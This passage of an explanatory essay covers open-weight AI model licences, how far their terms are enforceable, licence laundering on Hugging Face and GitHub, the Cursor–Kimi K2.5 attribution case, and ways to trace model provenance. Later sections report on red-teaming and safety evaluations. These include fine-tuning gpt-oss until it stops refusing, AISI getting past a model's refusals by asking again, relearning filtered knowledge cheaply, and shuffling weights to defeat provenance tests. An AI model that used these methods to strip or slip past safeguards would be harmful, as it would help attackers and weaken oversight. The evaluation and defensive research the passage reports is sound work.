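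The example most threatening to AI licences is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold the data. X sued for breach of contract, among other things, but couldn't sue for copyright infringement, because its users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. Judge William Alsup dismissed the claims. He held that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system" and gave three reasons why this conflicted with the one Congress had made:

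1. X wanted to exclude others from posts that belonged to its users, although its licence from those users gave it no right to do so.
2. Its terms would have prevented uses that the law allows as fair use.
3. It would have gained control over facts such as usernames and numbers of likes, which copyright leaves free for everyone.

An AI developer that claimed contractual control over unprotected weights would face similar objections. But Alsup was a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow his ruling. He also distinguished X's standard terms, which apply to hundreds of millions of people, from a contract negotiated between two experienced businesses. The separate agreements that Moonshot requires from large hosting companies are more like negotiated contracts, so they should be less open to these objections than the standard licence everyone else gets.

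In November 2024 Alsup let X pursue a revised claim that Bright Data's collection had caused X's servers to fail. An open-weight developer couldn't make a similar claim, because people who run a downloaded model never use the developer's servers.

Henderson and Lemley expect some kinds of terms to fare worse than others. Their analysis suggests roughly the following prospects in the United States, assuming the user agreed to the terms.

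| Term | Prospects of a contract claim |
|---|---|
| Ban on training competing models | Poor, because it restricts copying and competition |
| Naming rules for modified models | Doubtful, because they are closely tied to copying and adaptation |
| Non-commercial use only | Depends on the court; it can resemble a price, but it also shuts out competitors |
| Ban on impersonation or malicious code | Better, because it concerns harm and not copying |
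| Promise to pay | Usually good |

A ban on harmful use has a different weakness, because contract damages cover only the developer's own losses. If somebody uses a modified Llama to cheat pensioners out of their savings, Meta may have lost nothing it could recover. Meta could ask a court to order the fraudster to stop, but it would have to find the fraudster first, and fraud is already a crime whether or not the license bans it.

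*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* is a critique of these terms rather than a neutral survey. Lemley has criticised this kind of contract since the 1990s, and both authors think the public generally benefits if most of these terms fail. They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. Still, they acknowledge that some terms might survive, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*. Their argument also depends heavily on US law. In the EU, for instance, the Court of Justice held in 2015 that EU database rules did not stop Ryanair from using contract terms to restrict flight data that had no copyright or database protection. National contract law could still limit such terms.

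AI companies have their own reason to avoid a test case. Many of them trained their models on websites whose terms may have prohibited it. If Google persuaded a court that Gemma's terms were binding, publishers could cite the decision against Google. When Henderson and Lemley wrote their article, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms.

### What the terms can still do

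A licence can influence people without a judge ruling on it. A large company that depends on a model has customers, investors and a legal department, and it would rather follow a doubtful term than spend years proving it invalid. Henderson and Lemley accept this point about corporate users. They also cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it. This influence is probably the best argument for keeping the terms, because most commercial use of open models goes through identifiable businesses, which a developer can influence without controlling every user.

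The terms deter careful people more than reckless ones, and criminals would ignore them. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, for example, forbids intentionally removing safety measures and makes no exception for researchers studying how easily they can be removed. A university might abandon such a study on legal advice.

Trademark law gives developers a more reliable right, because it protects a name and doesn't depend on who owns the weights. Meta could act against a seller who called an unrelated model "Llama 5", or who made customers think Meta had approved a modified version, even if the seller had never accepted a licence. But trademark law can't stop somebody from sharing the same model under another name, and it generally allows truthful statements such as "based on Llama".

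Trademark law is a poor way to force a company to give credit. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company edited a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own product. The US Supreme Court held that this wasn't a false statement about the origin of the goods. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, a company that puts its own brand on somebody else's model could make a similar argument.

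### What a developer could win

The clinic that fine-tunes a model to tidy up doctors' notes would normally owe the developer nothing, because it has followed the licence. If it accidentally broke a medical restriction or weakened a guardrail, the developer might have a contract claim but would struggle to show any loss, so it could expect a token award, like the dollar in *iRacing*. If the developer had a valid copyright and the licence had ended, it could treat further use as unlicensed copying and ask a court to stop it. That would be a serious problem for the clinic, but few developers would want the publicity of suing a clinic.

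The company that sells a modified Llama under its own brand, without displaying "Built with Llama", is a much better target because Meta can find it and it has revenue. If copyright protects the weights, Meta could argue that the credit is a condition of the license, as in *Jacobsen*, and seek damages and a court order against further use without the credit. It might lose that argument if a court read the requirement as a promise. Under contract law alone, Meta would have to put a value on the missing credit, and the company could argue that federal copyright law preempts the claim. Most likely, Meta's lawyers would send a letter and the company would add the credit.

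Moonshot would have a stronger claim against a large cloud provider that sold access to Kimi K3 without the required agreement. Moonshot could use the fees other providers pay as evidence of its losses. Courts are also more willing to enforce promises to pay than other restrictions on copying, although K3's licence doesn't itself set a price.

A developer could win very little against an anonymous uploader who removes a model's refusals. The clearest breach would involve Llama 3.2, whose terms prohibit removing safety measures. With a valid copyright, Meta could ask websites to take the model down, sue the uploader if it could identify them, and pursue others who copied the file. Without a copyright, Meta would have a contract claim against an uploader it couldn't identify, and probably no claim against people who downloaded the model without accepting its terms.

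Meta sent takedown requests under the DMCA in 2023, when unofficial copies of its first Llama model appeared online. Such requests depend on the sender owning a copyright. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the model spread and some recipients began to contest the requests.

The DMCA's rule against breaking through technical barriers, which Blizzard used against Glider, is unlikely to help either. In 2024 the Copyright Office said that bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning the model in a way that avoids them, doesn't count as breaking through such a barrier. Henderson and Lemley think a claim under the main US computer-hacking law would fail for a similar reason. Glider's users had to get past Warden to reach Blizzard's servers, whereas someone who has downloaded a model already has access to all of it.

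## Do the terms travel with the model, and can breaches be found?

A developer can't enforce a licence against somebody it doesn't know about. It relies on each person who shares a modified model to pass the terms on, and it must be able to recognise its own model later, possibly under another name. Researchers have measured how often people pass the terms on, mainly by comparing the licence label on a Hugging Face release with the labels on whatever people built from it.

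### From one model to the next

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can record which model it came from and choose a licence label, such as "gemma" or "apache-2.0". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. In the 320,065 cases where a model's licence could be compared with its parent's, the two differed 14.98% of the time, or in about 48,000 cases.

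The licence changes mostly went in one direction. Laufer and colleagues looked for a way to list the 20 most common licences so that models tended to move down the list. If people changed licences at random, about half the changes would go down any such list. With the best ordering, 84% did. That list began with the Gemma licence and several Llama and RAIL licences, and ended mostly with permissive licences and copyleft ones, which have a pass-down clause like the GNU General Public License's. Models under the Gemma licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's use restrictions.

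Somebody who relabels a modified Gemma 3 as Apache 2.0 has probably broken Google's pass-down clause, unless they included Google's terms elsewhere. Many other licence changes are lawful. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence, for example, lets people put their own terms on modified versions. The true breach rate could therefore be lower than 15%. It could also be higher, because an uploader can keep the right label but leave out the licence itself, or hide a model's origin by leaving the parent field blank, which keeps the model out of the data.

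About 85% of the models had the same licence label as their parent, so the name of the licence usually travels from one model to the next, but the explanation of it may not. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that documents a model, was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of the modified models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the models' makers put little work into the cards.

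### From models to applications

Far fewer labels survive when programmers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1.6 million models, selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and searched for them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They excluded projects that only mentioned a model in a comment by analysing the structure of each Python file to find commands that load a model. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 projects.

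Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licences, judged by a table of which licences are compatible. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that kept that kind of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which rules are applied. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the table behind the European Commission's licensing tool to the same links, the rate was 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. They argue that these older tables miss most conflicts because they were designed for ordinary software and ignore the special terms of AI licences.

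That is a good reason to distrust the low figures, but the high one has a problem too. Many of the projects probably just download the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on such a project has licensed only their own code, and the user still gets the model under its original terms. A project that includes the weights is different, because its author is passing on a copy. The study is therefore better evidence that programmers don't mention the model's terms than that a third of them have breached a licence.

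In July 2026, the same research group published *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. The study counted two kinds of what the group calls licence laundering. In one, a dataset or model with no declared licence is followed in the chain by a model or application with a clear one, so the rights look more certain than they are. In the other, one type of licence replaces another, such as a permissive licence replacing a RAIL.

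Applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept those licences in only 4.2% of cases and replaced them with permissive ones in 78%. For example, StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a RAIL, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped the RAIL label. Applications kept copyleft licences much more often, in 39% of cases. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software tools have supported copyleft for decades, whereas no existing tool tracks AI licences from Hugging Face to GitHub.

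The study also found that 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. A few popular datasets caused most of these cases. For example, 243 models derive from ImageNet-1K, a widely used image collection with no declared licence, yet 208 of those models have a declared licence.

Counting chains gives popular models a lot of weight. One small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it could account for as many as

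21 × 1,656 = 34,776

chains, or 15% of the total. The percentages are a better guide to what happens around popular models than to how a typical programmer behaves. The sample also covers only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

Jewitt and colleagues think "laundering" probably happens because developers run into terms they can't satisfy and then choose a permissive licence or none at all, so it may be less deliberate than the word suggests. Both GitHub studies also compare labels and don't observe what anyone does with the model. They could therefore count a harmless homework helper that dropped StarCoder's label as a breach and miss a fraudulent application with the correct labels.

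### Permissive labels without the licence

Permissive licences require so little that compliance should be easy. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. They selected datasets, models and applications labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause) and downloaded the files likely to contain licence information. They then used a scanner to check whether the files contained at least 90% of the licence's text and whether they included a notice naming a copyright holder.

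| | Number checked | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. The audit separately covered 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, and only seven had both the text and the notice. The scanner may have missed a few licences in unusual places, but this could explain only a small part of the gap, since the method for choosing files found about 94% of the relevant ones in a test.

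The design of the two websites probably explains much more. GitHub projects usually have a separate licence file, whereas people on Hugging Face usually put a licence label in the model card. Someone who chooses "MIT" there may reasonably think that is all they need to do.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that a licence label without the licence text leaves permission ambiguous, and that some reuse might legally count as unlicensed copying. But a developer that had labelled its own model "MIT" would have difficulty suing somebody for relying on that label. The more practical problem is that the next person must pass on a notice they never received. Even when a model included everything required, the application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%), although applications that just download the model may not have had to.

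These omissions do little harm in themselves, but they suggest that pass-down clauses are unrealistic. Those clauses require people to include several pages of use restrictions in an enforceable agreement, and most people don't even include the short MIT text.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its popular coding tool, Cursor. The company advertised the model as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and said it had made it by further training a base model, which it didn't name.

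A developer who uses the name Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's API traffic through a program that could read it and saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The name pointed to Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had released in January, and to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again, but Fynn's post about the discovery got 2.6 million views.

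Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day. He said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake.

Moonshot AI's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 requires very large products to display the model's name prominently in their user interface. A commenter in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, an online discussion of the newer model's release, quoted the same rule with the name changed to "Kimi K2.5". The rule covers derivative works, so Cursor couldn't avoid it just by doing most of the training itself.

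Cursor was worth $29.3 billion and very probably exceeded the rule's threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue. If so, the public licence required it to show Kimi's name inside the product, and a mention in a blog post would not have been enough. But Cursor may have had different terms. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Moonshot didn't say whether the partnership replaced the display rule, and it didn't accuse Cursor of a breach. VentureBeat said only that Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first.

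The dispute over credit ended with Cursor promising to name the base model next time and, later that month, publishing a technical report on how it had trained Composer 2. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked Kimi's developers and Fireworks. Cursor also built its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

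Moonshot had good reasons to be friendly. Kimi's use in a famous American product had just shown that it was good enough to build on, and a public quarrel might have discouraged other customers. Cursor also had a reputation to protect, so it admitted the omission quickly. Other developers could use this case as a model for enforcement only if the offender were similarly concerned about its reputation.

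The episode had political consequences. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported in April that two committees of the US House of Representatives had begun asking Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. The committees objected to the models' Chinese origin, not to any missing credit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their findings in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that this use is hard to trace because anyone can download the weights without dealing with the developer.

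The committees relied largely on companies to tell them which models they used. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash had all given briefings. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash said it had spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so the developers had no customer records that would have revealed this use.

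### How to test where a model came from

A mod's origin is obvious because the mod loads only in the game it was made for, and its maker has to name that game so that players know what to buy. A modified model usually runs by itself, and its seller may prefer customers to think it is original. Fynn didn't need to test Composer 2 to identify its base model, because Cursor had left the base model's name in its traffic. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. If Cursor had done so, outsiders would have needed another way to identify the base model.

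The most direct method is to compare weights. Before training, a developer normally fills a model with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the existing weights only a little. A tester can take the same matrix from both models and calculate the similarity

s = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights in matching positions. Identical matrices score 1. Two unrelated matrices of random numbers with 2,880 rows and 2,880 columns would typically score within about 1/2,880, or 0.0003, of zero. If fine-tuning changed the weights by random amounts about 5% as large as the weights themselves, the score would still be about 0.999. Compression has a similarly small effect, because it mostly rounds the numbers.

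Someone who expects this test can try to defeat it by shuffling the units inside the model and rearranging the connected weights to match. The units have no natural order, so the model still gives exactly the same answers. Weights in the same position no longer match, however, and the tester has to work out which units correspond before comparing them. Very heavy further training also makes the comparison harder. A distilled model tests as unrelated, which is correct in one sense, because it contains none of the teacher's weights.

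The tester needs both weight files, so this method suits models that people upload to Hugging Face. It wouldn't have helped Fynn, who could only send requests to Cursor's servers.

With a hosted product, a tester can instead send the same prompts to the product and to the suspected base model, and count how often both produce the same next word. Suppose they match on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while unrelated models typically match on 500. Chance would normally move the count by only about 16, so something must connect the two models. That connection might not be shared weights, because two developers may have trained on much of the same text, or one may have distilled the other's model. A product's system prompt and filters can also change its answers enough to hide a real connection.

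A developer can prepare for this problem by planting a fingerprint before release. The developer trains the model to answer a strange, secret prompt with a particular code, and later sends that prompt to any product it suspects. If the code is eight random letters and digits, an unrelated model has about a one in 2.8 trillion chance of producing it by luck. A match is therefore strong evidence that the product is built on the developer's model, as long as the secret hasn't leaked and nobody has copied the fingerprint into another model.

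The absence of a match is much weaker evidence than a match, because fine-tuning or merging may erase the fingerprint and a company can filter out strange prompts. Each time the developer runs the test, it also reveals the secret to the company. And the developer can't add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded.

False alarms matter most when a developer searches widely. A test that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models could produce up to 18,600 false matches on a site with 1.86 million models. A developer would do better to use these tests to check a specific suspicion, such as one raised by a customer's complaint, and then look for other evidence. Uploaders declared the source model for 29.6% of the models in Jewitt and colleagues' February audit. Those models can be traced without a test, but their uploaders are the least likely to be hiding anything.

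### From finding a model to proving a breach

Identifying the base model proves a breach only if its licence requires something the user failed to do. A missing "Built with Llama" notice, for example, is easy to check from the outside.

Breaches of use restrictions are much harder to find. If somebody runs a modified Gemma 3 on their own computer to write scam emails, Google receives no requests or logs. A victim can't see which model wrote an email, and one email is far too little text for a reliable comparison of outputs. Google might find out only if police seized the computer or the scammer talked. Even Anthropic, which could read every conversation, struggled to recognise the studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles.

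This difficulty probably helps explain why public enforcement of use restrictions is rare. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuit over such terms, and Meta's takedown requests in 2023 concerned unauthorised copies of Llama, not harmful uses of it. Developers may also send private warnings, which would leave no public record.

Owners of ordinary open-source software have had more success in court, as Jewitt's group notes in its audits. In 2023, a court in Milan held that a company had lost its permission by breaking the terms of a BSD licence, so its commercial distribution was infringement. In 2024, a French appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GNU General Public License. In both cases, the owners had copyright in code that people wrote, and they could prove a breach by examining what the other company distributed, without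 finding out what anybody used the software for.

Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders not to rely on labels and to add separate contracts or gated access. Gated access requires people to apply or accept terms before they can download a model. This gives the developer a list of names, but people who download a re-uploaded copy won't be on it.

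## How much more harm can a modified model do than a mod?

Undetected breaches matter less if they do little damage, as is mostly the case for game companies. Two of the most harmful episodes in modding cost people money and caused a lot of trouble, but companies and players could repair most of the damage.

### Hot Coffee and the infected Minecraft mods

In June 2005 a Dutch modder, Patrick Wildenborg, released Hot Coffee, a mod for the PC version of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas. It unlocked a crude sex scene that Rockstar had cut from the game but left in its files. In July the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which rates games in the United States, changed the game's rating from Mature to Adults Only. Large American shops generally don't stock Adults Only games, so they stopped selling it. Rockstar released a patch and then a new edition without the scene, and the new edition was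 rated Mature. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, lost sales, and in 2009 it agreed to pay about $20 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit partly about the mod.

In June 2023 attackers uploaded infected Minecraft mods to CurseForge and Bukkit, two popular mod sites, partly through modders' hacked accounts. The malware, known as Fractureiser, stole login details and replaced cryptocurrency addresses that players copied with the attackers' own, to redirect payments. It also infected other Minecraft mods on the same computer. Volunteers published tools for detecting it, the sites removed the files, and a hosting company shut down the server that supplied the malware's more harmful parts. Some stolen money was probably gone for good, but victims could clean their computers and change their passwords.

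A mod can do only what the game or an ordinary program can do. The Fractureiser malware, which spread through Minecraft mods, would have been just as harmful inside a fake calculator app. An AI model can help its user with anything it has learned, so the possible harm from a modified model grows with the original's abilities.

Hot Coffee does resemble one kind of modified model. Rockstar had blocked the scene without deleting it, so Wildenborg only had to remove the block. Similarly, a model that refuses to help with a weapon because of its safety training may still contain the relevant knowledge, and further training can remove the refusals. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

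### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer that tests only the version it plans to release will therefore underestimate what people can do with it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

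Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model still did as well as before on general tests.

The biology results were less alarming. Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about equal to o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model.

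Training on 264 hacking puzzles made hardly any difference. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. Every model they tested, including o3, failed every time it tried to attack simulated computer networks without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field.

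This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, but the training sets were small, the software tools were simple, and a determined attacker might have taught the model knowledge that OpenAI had left out. The results are also weak evidence about today's models, since o3 is now well behind the best. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

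### Outside tests of open models

Government testers have found rapid progress since then, especially in hacking. In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It found that the model still trailed the leading American models and improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model.

By the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was getting stronger results. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

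The open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI released its weights. They used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives these averages.

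| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if given initial access. On a second test, which used 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The best US models gained that ability for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

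Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. The institutes also turned off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would therefore get less help from those models than the scores suggest, whereas anyone who downloads K3 gets the ability the institutes measured.

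A result from October is closer to real crime. When programmers fix a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected code can become public before the update reaches users. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

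### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open model's score and look up when the best closed model first reached it. Epoch AI used this method and found an average gap of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied it to hacking, also for Epoch AI. The most recent figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published on 3 December 2026.

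| Source | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

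The best open model is about three months behind in general ability and perhaps half a year behind in hacking. Barry's comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the hacking gap may have changed since. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests open models have been catching up.

AISI treats the gap as preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. The time helps only if defenders know what is coming and can act quickly. AISI also warns that its results don't show whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

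### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Rockstar's lasting solution to Hot Coffee was to delete the scene. An AI developer can try something similar by filtering its training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

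Filtering held up far better than safeguards added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes the filtered models as more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material. The survey contrasts filtering with "unlearning", in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The best unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training, while O'Brien's filtered models withstood up to 10,000.

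But 10,000 steps are cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked out that one such training run would take about 10 hours on a data-centre chip, or

10 hours × $5 an hour = $50.

This assumes that the attacker knows how to train the model and already has suitable data. For the most dangerous subjects, finding that data may be much harder than paying for the chip. Filtering also can't stop a model from using harmful information that a user puts in the prompt, although O'Brien and colleagues found that a different safeguard, applied after training, could help.

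Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained models on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Scientists use such models to design drugs and predict how mutations change a protein, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

The filter was fairly selective. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a range from 13% to 60%, and most of the loss in the largest model came from one family of viruses.

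Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, the computing cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could be much higher for a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights. At these prices, filtering is a weak justification unless the missing data is hard to get.

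Light filtering may achieve even less. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model in October 2026. The company noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as training continued, though no one had intended this, so it removed security-related material from two stages of training before releasing the weights. An internal test required the model to produce working attacks on recently discovered flaws in real software. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

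Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download, and that the released version remained much better at these tasks than Kimi K3. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning could restore, a question OpenAI had tried to answer for gpt-oss. Still, Moonshot published a figure that made its own safeguard look modest, and other developers could usefully do the same.

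### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July alarmed Silicon Valley because a Chinese open model had nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. On 24 July a large group of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI joined them over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

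*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed letter on Microsoft's website, concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It argues that openness is still good for security because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. It also argues that many independent researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects a great many people.

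On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He agreed with the letter that open models increase competition and give customers more control.

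Amodei disagreed about safety. He thought powerful open models were at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders as the reverse. His main example was biology, where AI might help someone quickly produce a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to decide which ones were too dangerous.

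Each side had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many of the other signatories use open models to avoid paying for closed ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim.

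The letter compares open models to open-source software, and the comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix that most users want to install. A criminal who uses a model for fraud has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses. But openness does help researchers build better safeguards for later models. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so others could study them, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights.

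Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. A software company can use an open model to look for flaws in its own code, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 started from existing fixes, so faster updates would leave attackers less time. Nobody can update human bodies this way, which makes Amodei's argument much stronger for biology than for hacking.

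A model could pass the tests Amodei proposes and become dangerous after somebody fine-tunes it. The Singapore Consensus notes that researchers still don't know how to estimate rigorously the worst that a model could do after realistic tampering. Amodei accepted that testing would also have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had signed the letter.

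### How much harm is new?

Supporters of open models often argue that a release should be judged by the harm it adds, because withholding a model achieves little if criminals can already download an equally capable one, and it deprives everyone else of the benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave this argument more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had given it for earlier releases, because the company couldn't intervene after publishing the weights. They found that another open model already scored about as well as unmodified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

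Choosing what to compare a new model with is difficult. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with that of closed models that had been public for at least three months. But people use those models through services that can filter requests and ban accounts, so an attacker may not get the same help from them.

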